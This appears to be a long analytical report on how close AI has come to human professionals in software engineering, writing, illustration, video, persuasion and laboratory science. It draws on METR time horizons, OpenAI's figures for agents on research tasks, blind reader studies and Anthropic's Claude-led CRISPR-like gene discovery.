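The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 or 28 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the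 estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some doublings are easier than others. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, human time is a very weak predictor of how hard a task is for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed the easier range some time ago, which makes their recent gains more impressive.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that AI companies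 improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy when tests can show whether a program works and hard when nobody will know for months whether an idea was good.

### Agents on real work at OpenAI

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, unlike most programming work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, covers tasks that its own researchers gave to agents. OpenAI estimates that from March to October the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

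Success depended heavily on the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
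| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The two lowest rates are for building software, even though programming is supposed to be AI's strongest field. Code that serves models has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on expensive chips, so a change can pass its tests and still be useless. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

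A rough calculation shows where agents have improved. If each of OpenAI's success rates applies at the middle of its range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's curve gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam, who also adjusted for vague requests and faulty tools, gets 16 minutes for OpenAI too, and 9 minutes for Google. The growing 50% horizon benefits employers who can easily check the work, but those who need to trust it without checking have gained very little.

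METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, 15 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times people who are new to the code, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast, so the same task would count as much shorter inside a company. But Naam estimates that the benchmark trend puts the newest models at 33 times OpenAI's figure, so a tenfold correction would still leave a gap of more than three times. The messiness of real work probably explains much of the rest. METR found that agents' success dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

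According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the improvement in its figures may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would raise the success rate even if the AI had not improved. They may also have started delegating harder tasks, which would hide real progress.

In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its staff to keep the agents for three months. A team of ten that would accept this trade must think that six people with agents do at least as much as ten without, a gain of about two thirds per person. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. Few employers would spend that much on each programmer, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices.

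### What a rewrite costs

The clearest evidence of cost parity comes from rewriting existing software. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex newsletter, November 2026) reported that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

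Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, and a team has five engineers. Without AI, the project would have taken an estimated "year or two" and cost $1.25 million to $2.5 million. With AI, the lead engineer's time cost about $73,000. If the other four each spent a quarter of their time helping, that added another $73,000, bringing the total to about $266,000. Even if all five had worked on it full time, the total would have been about $485,000, less than 40% of the lowest estimate without AI. The weak point is the estimate of "a year or two", which comes from the engineer who led the project.

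Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, described a faster case in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 27 weeks just to read the original code, so nobody could have checked the whole port by reading it in that time. Most of the checking was done by running Bun's tests. Willison (2026) notes in a blog post that these were written in a third language, TypeScript, so agents could run the same tests on the new version. The Rust compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in the Zig version.

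A rewrite suits AI unusually well because, unlike in most programming projects, an existing program already defines what the new one should do. Firms also used to avoid rewrites. Willison recalls the standard advice, from 2000, never to rewrite a large program from scratch. Few managers would have paid $2.5 million to replace software that already worked, so AI may have displaced very few programmers by doing this work.

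### More code, less extra value

In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI. That result is out of date because the models were much weaker. METR's latest follow-up, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is a pilot published on 30 November. It randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI, so the pilot measures the gain from a better model and can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. It also covers only one task, whose result can be measured by timing the script.

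*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole company over a longer period, with data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The paper compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and uses colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends.

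The company came close to its target only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with practice. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Code changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. With stricter controls for the calendar month, the gain was about 1.5 times instead of 2. It was largest in newer code and very small in old code. He and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper limit than an industry average, because the company was keen on AI and put no cap on its use.

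The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, which suggests that quality held up. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes, and more and more human reviews were approvals without comment. Review had become a weak link, a necessary step that limits total output when it is slow or done badly. Developers only revert mistakes they notice, and a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have missed a design that will be hard to maintain. The company also had more code to maintain, about 6.5 million lines in 2026 compared with 4 million in 2024.

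Even good code has little economic value until someone uses it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A simple model shows how both figures can be true. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The release then takes about 77% of the original time, so a team can put out 30% more releases. If AI wrote the code instantly, the team could still put out only 56% more, because choosing features, reviewing changes and talking to customers would take as long as before.

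## Writing, illustration and video production

Essays, drawings and films have no automatic tests like those for programs, so judgments of AI's work depend on who the judges are. They can also depend on whether the judges know that AI made one of the pieces, and whether they read a page or a whole book.

### Reviewing, with and without right answers

One part of reviewing a scientific paper, finding errors, can be scored objectively by planting errors in advance. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers found 27% of the errors that researchers had planted in three papers on clinical trials. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 AI models the same kind of test, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report from November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and even the weakest model found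 more than half. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison slightly unfair, because a human reviewer may stop after the first fatal flaw while a model keeps looking.

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard asked whether humans or AI write better peer reviews overall, which is harder to settle. They collected 134 reviews that scholars had been paid to write for rapidPeer, a reviewing service at Harvard, and had Claude Opus review the same papers. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that another model, GPT-5.5, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If each editor judged all ten, that is 26 of 30 verdicts, a clear result from a very small sample. GPT-5.5's verdict adds little, given how badly an automated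 judge overrated AI work on the Remote Labor Index. King had expected to find good reasons to keep human reviewers, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the result. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, finds the paper interesting but thinks it doesn't support its headline claims. He also describes critics' worry that if journals adopt standard prompts, the prompts would lock in whatever views dominate a discipline at the time.

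Reviewers who use AI on their own do worse. *More Versus Better* (2026), by the editors of the journal *Organization Science*, covers 6,957 submissions over five years. More than 30% of the journal's reviews now involve some AI, and those reviews are harder to read and discuss the data less, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026). King and Worthington used one strong model with carefully written criteria, and a busy reviewer may use neither. Submissions to the journal have also risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT, while the quality of the writing has fallen. This doesn't prove that AI makes a given author write worse, because easier drafting may have brought in papers that their authors would otherwise have abandoned.

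### Short passages of literary prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each writer and each model received a scene description and wrote up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. Readers then saw two unlabelled excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better-written one and the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

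Some of the AI excerpts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which worked from instructions and a few examples. The others came from ChatGPT, which the researchers fine-tuned for each author by training it further on that author's complete works.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a second paper on the experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report that the trained writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only a prompt. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of cases. The general readers, by contrast, chose the prompted AI's excerpts for quality 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

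The 2025 paper also estimates how often each group would choose the fine-tuned AI:

| Readers | Better written | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 70% | 80% |

The paper's abstract gives these results as odds ratios, which make the effects look much larger. Its ratio of 8.16 for style among trained writers is the same finding as the 74% in the table. It is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, or about (74/26)².

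Fine-tuning seems to work by removing habits that trained readers dislike, such as frequent clichés. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, classified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

The two groups of readers also wanted different things. General readers explained their choices by flow and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner life of the characters. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 on the quality of prompted excerpts, and the general readers scored 0.08. A publisher who sells to general readers still has good reason to care about their preference, but it is an average over people who agreed only slightly more than chance.

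By 2025, fine-tuned AI had matched trained writers, mostly aged 25 to 35, at imitating a famous author such as Margaret Atwood in 450-word passages. The test doesn't show how AI would compare with Atwood writing as herself.

Fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. Chakrabarty and colleagues put this at about 0.3% of what their writers would charge for a novel of that length, which implies a fee of roughly $27,000. The $81 excludes the work of turning raw excerpts into a book. A 100,000-word novel is about 222 excerpts. If an editor at $60 an hour spent half an hour fitting each one into the story, the total would be about $6,700, a quarter of the writer's fee. At about two hours per excerpt, the saving would disappear. The experiment does not show whether two hours per excerpt would be enough to produce a good novel.

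Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers that they had preferred AI excerpts, then interviewed them. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some moved towards valuing writing for its process and intention rather than its quality on the page, a view that blind tests can't refute because they hide the process.

Larger audiences have taken part in less careful tests. In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of short passages, one by a published author and one by AI. More than 86,000 people took it and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to SmarterX, which concluded that the writing gap had closed. Chance can't explain an eight-point lead among so many people, but the quiz tested only five pairs. In the blog post *AI or Humans?*, Leddy (2026) points out that Claude also chose the human passages, and that not all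 of them were especially good. In a fair test, someone other than the AI would choose the human passages.

People's failure to identify AI writing is also weaker evidence of parity than it seems. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* discusses a 2024 experiment in which participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. They evidently sensed some difference between the two kinds of poem but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who learned what to look for might do much better.

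### Longer texts

Readers of longer texts slightly prefer human work. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers of fiction compared professional and AI translations of an 8,000-word book excerpt. In close reading, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68%. When reading for immersion, they preferred it in 19 of 30, but if readers had no preference, the human version would do at least that well about one time in ten. The AI translations were readable and hard to detect, but their quality varied more within a book. Readers praised the human versions for their naturalness and "soul". Every automatic measure of translation quality, including scores from other AI models, favoured the AI, so a publisher relying on those measures would have picked the version readers liked less.

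Sameness is another weakness that a comparison of two passages can't reveal. *StoryScope* (2026) examined 51,336 stories that five AI models had written from 10,272 prompts, describing each by its narrative choices instead of its wording. The five models' stories formed a tight cluster, well apart from the human ones. Even after the stories were edited for style, narrative choices alone were enough to sort AI stories from human ones with a score of 93.9 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. A reader may like any one of these stories very much, but a magazine editor who needs twelve different stories a year would notice the similarity within a few months.

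Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes One Useful Thing, a newsletter about using AI, still called AI "quite a bad long-form writer" in October 2026, in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*. The next month he tested Claude Fable 5.2 on long projects, which he describes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. In one, the model had to find an open question in entrepreneurship research, get the data and write a paper, while other agents acted as critics. It studied what happens to company registrations when governments change the filing fee. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, and it took him less than an hour. It was also 182 pages long, because each criticism led to another analysis and the agents never cut anything.

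In another project, Fable 5.2 built a website that recreated a literature course the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Critic agents reviewed every word, fact-checkers compared the claims with the sources, and Mollick found no major errors. But he called the first version "accurate and joyless", and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint but had not identified any of them itself.

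This is one user's experience. He knew he was judging AI, and he wonders whether he had failed to say what he wanted. But the pattern fits the way the agents worked. A fact-checking agent can compare a claim with its source, but it can't learn from the sources that a reader will be bored by page 40. Someone with taste therefore still has to read the whole of a long draft, which takes more time as drafts get longer. Fable 5.2 analyzed as well as a good graduate student but was worse than an ordinary editor at cutting.

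### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasive writing by whether it changes readers' minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control, and how much further AI moved it.

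| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policies, had paid time for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote more and used more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance. No individual debater, canvasser or member of the public reliably beat the AI's average.

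The AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well. The tie explains the AI's advantage but doesn't protect canvassers' jobs, because no employer would slow the AI down.

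Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. An employer liable for the AI's claims would therefore need to check them. At one minute per claim, checking 37 claims would take more than twice as long as the typical 14-minute conversation.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more.

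Most of the effect on opinions had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also gone at a follow-up about four and a half months later.

AI has beaten professionals at persuading strangers by text, on a platform where people were paid to take part. Canvassers may be much better in person than in a chat window, and few people would listen to 1,900 words of argument on their doorstep. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that a friend or family doctor, or an experienced salesperson or negotiator, might do better than the groups they tested.

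### Telling people that AI made it

Most of these tests did not tell judges whether a person or an AI had made the work. Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024), in *Creative and Strategic Capacities of Generative AI*, tested what happens when judges suspect AI. In 2023 they asked about 1,250 Americans and two chatbots for short creative answers, such as a description of a future city, and had more than 3,000 other people rate the answers. ChatGPT's answers received higher ratings than the human ones. Raters who were told that AI might have written some of the texts gave lower ratings to the ones they believed were AI-made.

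ChatGPT still won easily, because the raters were poor at telling its texts from human ones. They recognised 58% of its texts and wrongly suspected 35% of the human ones. If suspicion lowers a text's score by one point, ChatGPT loses 0.58 points on average and the human writers lose 0.35, so the gap narrows by only 0.23. With accurate labels, ChatGPT would lose the full point and the human writers would lose nothing. Labels seem to matter less for persuasion, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that labelling a message as AI-made reduced its persuasiveness.

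Sellers have little reason to label books as AI-written. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) covers 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether AI had written any of the text. Books with more than 25% AI text made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales, though some sold well. The researchers used Pangram to detect AI text, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Since Pangram missed 97% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models in Chakrabarty's experiment, the true share of these books could be higher.

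Detectors can also put human writers under suspicion. In 2026 Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a story about a father who becomes obsessed with exotic fish. Days later *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost the entire story as AI-made. Kundizeza denied using AI. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that investigators examined his drafts and document timestamps and established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours. On 11 November the trustees confirmed the award in a statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page. *The Atlantic* defended its article, noting that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners fully human. NPR adds that the writers accused in this year's prize scandals were all nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias. Writers who want to sell their work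 as human may now need to keep their drafts as evidence.

Some readers don't need a label to know that a text is AI-generated, because they generated it themselves. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that chatbot users generate a great deal of fiction. Someone who wants a story about her own characters on demand would probably never have hired a novelist. For her, AI only has to be better than having no story, which it has been for a long time.

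### Illustration

Artists and other people also judge AI illustrations differently. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research by Porquet and colleagues showing that artists can consider AI copies of their styles failures while other people are ready to use the copies in place of the artists' work. They also cite a survey of 432 people who tended to rate their own AI pictures higher than other people's. A parent who generates a bedtime book about her son may therefore prefer it to a professional's simply because she made it.

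Buyers rarely take the first picture. Mollick had AI make many versions of the charts for his October article and picked the ones he liked. Suppose an AI picture beats a professional's in 40% of blind comparisons. If a client can ask for five AI pictures and the results are independent, the chance that at least one beats the professional's is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The real figure would be lower because pictures from one model tend to resemble one another, and the client has to be able to recognise the best one. Even so, a blind test that uses a single picture from each side underrates AI for buyers who can choose among several.

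An advertiser can compare two pictures without judging taste by showing each to half of its audience and counting the clicks. But whole commissions test more of what illustrators do. On the Remote Labor Index, AI agents matched paid freelancers on some logos and advertisements, which are mostly standalone images.

A picture book requires much more, partly because its characters have to look the same on every page. An image generator turns a description into a single grid of pixels. It draws a fox in a red coat afresh on each page, so the ears or the coat buttons can change even if it has an earlier page to copy from. An illustrator working in layers keeps the coat separate from the fox and the woods. If the author decides in the last week that the coat should be green, the illustrator recolours one layer in each of 32 files, which might take half an hour.

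Suppose half of the generator's pictures match the reference drawing and the art director needs three minutes to judge each one. A 32-page book then takes 64 attempts on average, which is a little over three hours of her time, or $192 at $60 an hour. An illustrator would cost far more. But if changing the coat means redrawing every page, she must judge all the pages again, because something else may have moved. Ten rounds of changes would cost another $1,920, and the publisher would still have no layered file for the poster or the paperback cover.

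AI can avoid some of these problems by writing code or operating drawing software instead of generating the finished image. It then produces separate shapes that a person can move and recolour, and it can reuse the same fox on every page. But it has to draw well with those tools, which is a different skill from generating an attractive image. In the bathroom project on the Remote Labor Index, the generated picture was attractive but the 3D model was crude.

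AI has therefore matched working freelancers on some individual designs. The logos and advertisements do not show that it has matched a professional illustrator on a book that must stay consistent through months of revisions.

### Video

Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and said that it should grab them quickly. Given only that prompt, the model used code to make a short film with a twist ending. He judged it to be about as good as a film a human expert could make with code alone. Few people make films this way, so the comparison is narrow, and it rests on one viewer's opinion rather than a blind test. But the model chose the idea, pacing and ending itself, so it did some of the work of a writer and director as well as an animator.

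Film made with code has the same advantages as a layered drawing. The program defines a character once and draws it in every frame, so the character stays the same between shots, and the film can be as long as the program runs. An editor can slow a scene down by changing a number. The method works well for animation and diagrams but poorly for convincing human faces.

Video generators work more like image generators. They turn a description into a clip that can look filmed, and the user has to make the clips fit together. Suppose a client orders an eight-minute film and the generator makes eight-second clips, half of them usable. Generating about 120 clips and watching the 16 minutes of footage to choose 60 is quick work. But the finished film has 59 joins. The actor's face, the light and the background sound may have to match at each one, and the story has to make sense across all of them.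 Before any of this, someone has to write the script and decide what each shot is for.

Checking video takes longer than checking pictures. An art director can judge a drawing at a glance, but someone has to rewatch an eight-minute film after each change to its pacing. Ten rounds of changes take 80 minutes of viewing, however fast the AI makes them.

Paid commissions include all of these steps. Video was one of the AI agents' weak fields on the Remote Labor Index in 2025. The animated advertisement Fable 5 made in July 2026 was better, but still not good enough for a client to accept. Fable 5.2 has since more than doubled Fable 5's overall success rate, so its video work has probably improved too.

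## Chemistry and biology

Much of what chemists and biologists produce at their desks still needs laboratory testing.

To develop a laundry detergent enzyme that removes grease in cold water, a biologist reads about known enzymes, thinks of changes to one of them and plans the experiments at her desk. In the laboratory, she gets bacteria to make each new version and measures how much grease it removes. She then analyses the results at her desk. AI can already do a lot of the desk work, but the laboratory work needs people, or robots that somebody has to buy and set up.

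### Tests against trained scientists

Two sets of questions from 2024 let researchers compare AI with working scientists. ChemBench has more than 2,700 chemistry questions. By 2025 the best models scored higher on average than the best chemists who took the test, although the models got some basic questions wrong and were overconfident. LAB-Bench has about 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research, and biologists at first beat the models on most of it.

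By October 2025 a model had scored slightly higher than humans on Protocol QA, a part of LAB-Bench in which the model reads a faulty laboratory procedure and picks the change that would make it work. McKay reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 against a human baseline of 0.79, and notes that Anthropic did not explain how it ran the test. On 100 questions the model's lead is four, which could easily be luck. The model is several generations old, so current ones probably do better.

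Picking the right repair from a list is a fair test of knowledge, but a biologist whose enzyme fails to remove any grease has no list to pick from, and the fault may not be in the procedure. Test designers have therefore moved towards research tasks that involve reading papers, writing code and designing experiments. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Predicts 4 Ways AI Will Advance Scientific Discovery* describes one such test, BioMysteryBench, in which Claude must analyse real biological datasets.

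Employers may also lack access to the AI abilities that tests measure. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models doing protein design and analytical chemistry, both part of early drug development. At the time, Anthropic blocked life science research tasks in its most capable model, presumably to prevent misuse, and was still planning an access programme for scientists. A laboratory choosing between a biologist and an AI therefore has to compare the biologist with the model it is allowed to use.

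### What scientists hand over

Scientists' use of AI gives a rougher measure of parity. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists, including chemists and biologists, sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists often asked the AI to propose a direction when they were looking for one, but when they were working out a specific research question, they usually brought their own idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

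They followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. A follow-up could be a question or a check as well as a correction, so a third is not an error rate, but it does show that much of the work still needs a scientist's attention. Life scientists who tried Claude Science, a research toolkit that Anthropic announced in June 2026, also had to check its work for mistakes, though its ideas often matched their own, according to The Scientist's *Early verdicts on Claude Science*.

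Even so, scientists report saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and mostly spending the time on more research. The figure comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that surveyed more than 600 scientists. It is the scientists' own estimate, and people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them.

### The enzyme search

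The most ambitious claim about AI doing a biologist's desk work came on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual group of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The genes resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing DNA. In CRISPR, bacteria store snippets of viral DNA between evenly spaced repeats and copy them into short pieces of RNA, which guide an enzyme to cut matching DNA.

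Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching and picked out 3,500 of the enzymes, which the company narrowed down to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

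Claude then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*. Human researchers did the laboratory experiments, which confirmed that the repeats produce short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing.

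The search itself was probably cheap. It used about 210 million tokens, which would cost $2,100 at an assumed price of $10 per million. That sum would cover 35 hours of work by a biologist who costs $60 an hour, and Anthropic thinks an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. The estimate excludes the time Anthropic's own scientists spent on the project.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". His team had studied the system for four years and used Anthropic's models for the last three, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, a Turkish report in Cumhuriyet based on a *New York Times* interview. He asked whether Claude had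 reached the result by its own reasoning or partly through his team's research.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not read them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the Copenhagen work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledged others had already identified the enzyme, and that the company claimed only the pattern of repeats beside it as new. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

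What the case shows about parity depends on the disputed question of whether people steered the agents towards this enzyme. If so, people did the hardest part, which was deciding what was worth a closer look. If not, the Copenhagen team provides an unplanned human comparison that reflects well on Claude, since specialists had thought the same system worth years of study. It would still be wrong to compare 21 hours with four years, because the team spent those years on much more than spotting a pattern.

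A proper test would give a dozen biologists the same database and request, then have experts rank everyone's candidates without knowing who had found them. It would also count the failures. Anthropic announced one find, but one promising lead from 20 attempts would not impress a biologist's colleagues if each lead took a month to test. Failures hardly matter while they use only computing time, but they matter much more once someone has to test the candidates in a laboratory.

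### How far laboratory work limits research

That expense is already causing queues. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If the detergent biologist can test ten enzymes a month and AI gives her 30 good suggestions, her backlog grows by 20 a month. Another suggestion is valuable only if it is better than those already waiting.

The economist Benjamin Jones had worked out the general form of this problem a year earlier in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his account, the gain from AI in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (November 2026), by Jones, Johannes Hermle, Lukas Althoff and others, quantified this.

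They started with a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 disciplines. They sorted about 207,000 research sessions with Claude by task and surveyed 528 scientists. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results for ordinary Claude sessions, which leave out the coding tool Claude Code:

| Kind of work | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions |
|---|---|---|
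| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Coming up with ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

A language model also scored how well AI could do each task in principle. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, researchers used Claude for the highest-scoring fifth of tasks two to four times as much as the time spent on those tasks would predict. They hardly used it for the lowest-scoring fifth, which contains most of the physical work.

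Finally, an economic model turned these scores into scenarios. If researchers used today's AI wherever it is capable, it would take over 27% to 52% of the hours a new study needs, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). Research output would roughly double in statistics and computer science. If AI did everything that requires no physical activity, output in those two fields could rise up to 15-fold, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, as EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports. 新智元's headline wrongly applies a 16-fold gain to all the world's research.

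A simple formula gives nearly the same answers. If every step is necessary, AI's steps take no time, and researchers move the hours they save to the steps that are left, then

output compared with today = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people.

With AI doing 52% of the work, the formula gives a 2.08-fold gain, close to the study's 2.02 for statistics and 1.96 for computer science. By the same formula, a 15-fold gain in computer science implies that people would keep about 7% of the work, and a 3.5-fold gain in biology implies about 29%.

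| Share of non-physical work that AI does | Computer science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 times | 3.5 times |
| 95% | 8.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 6.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |

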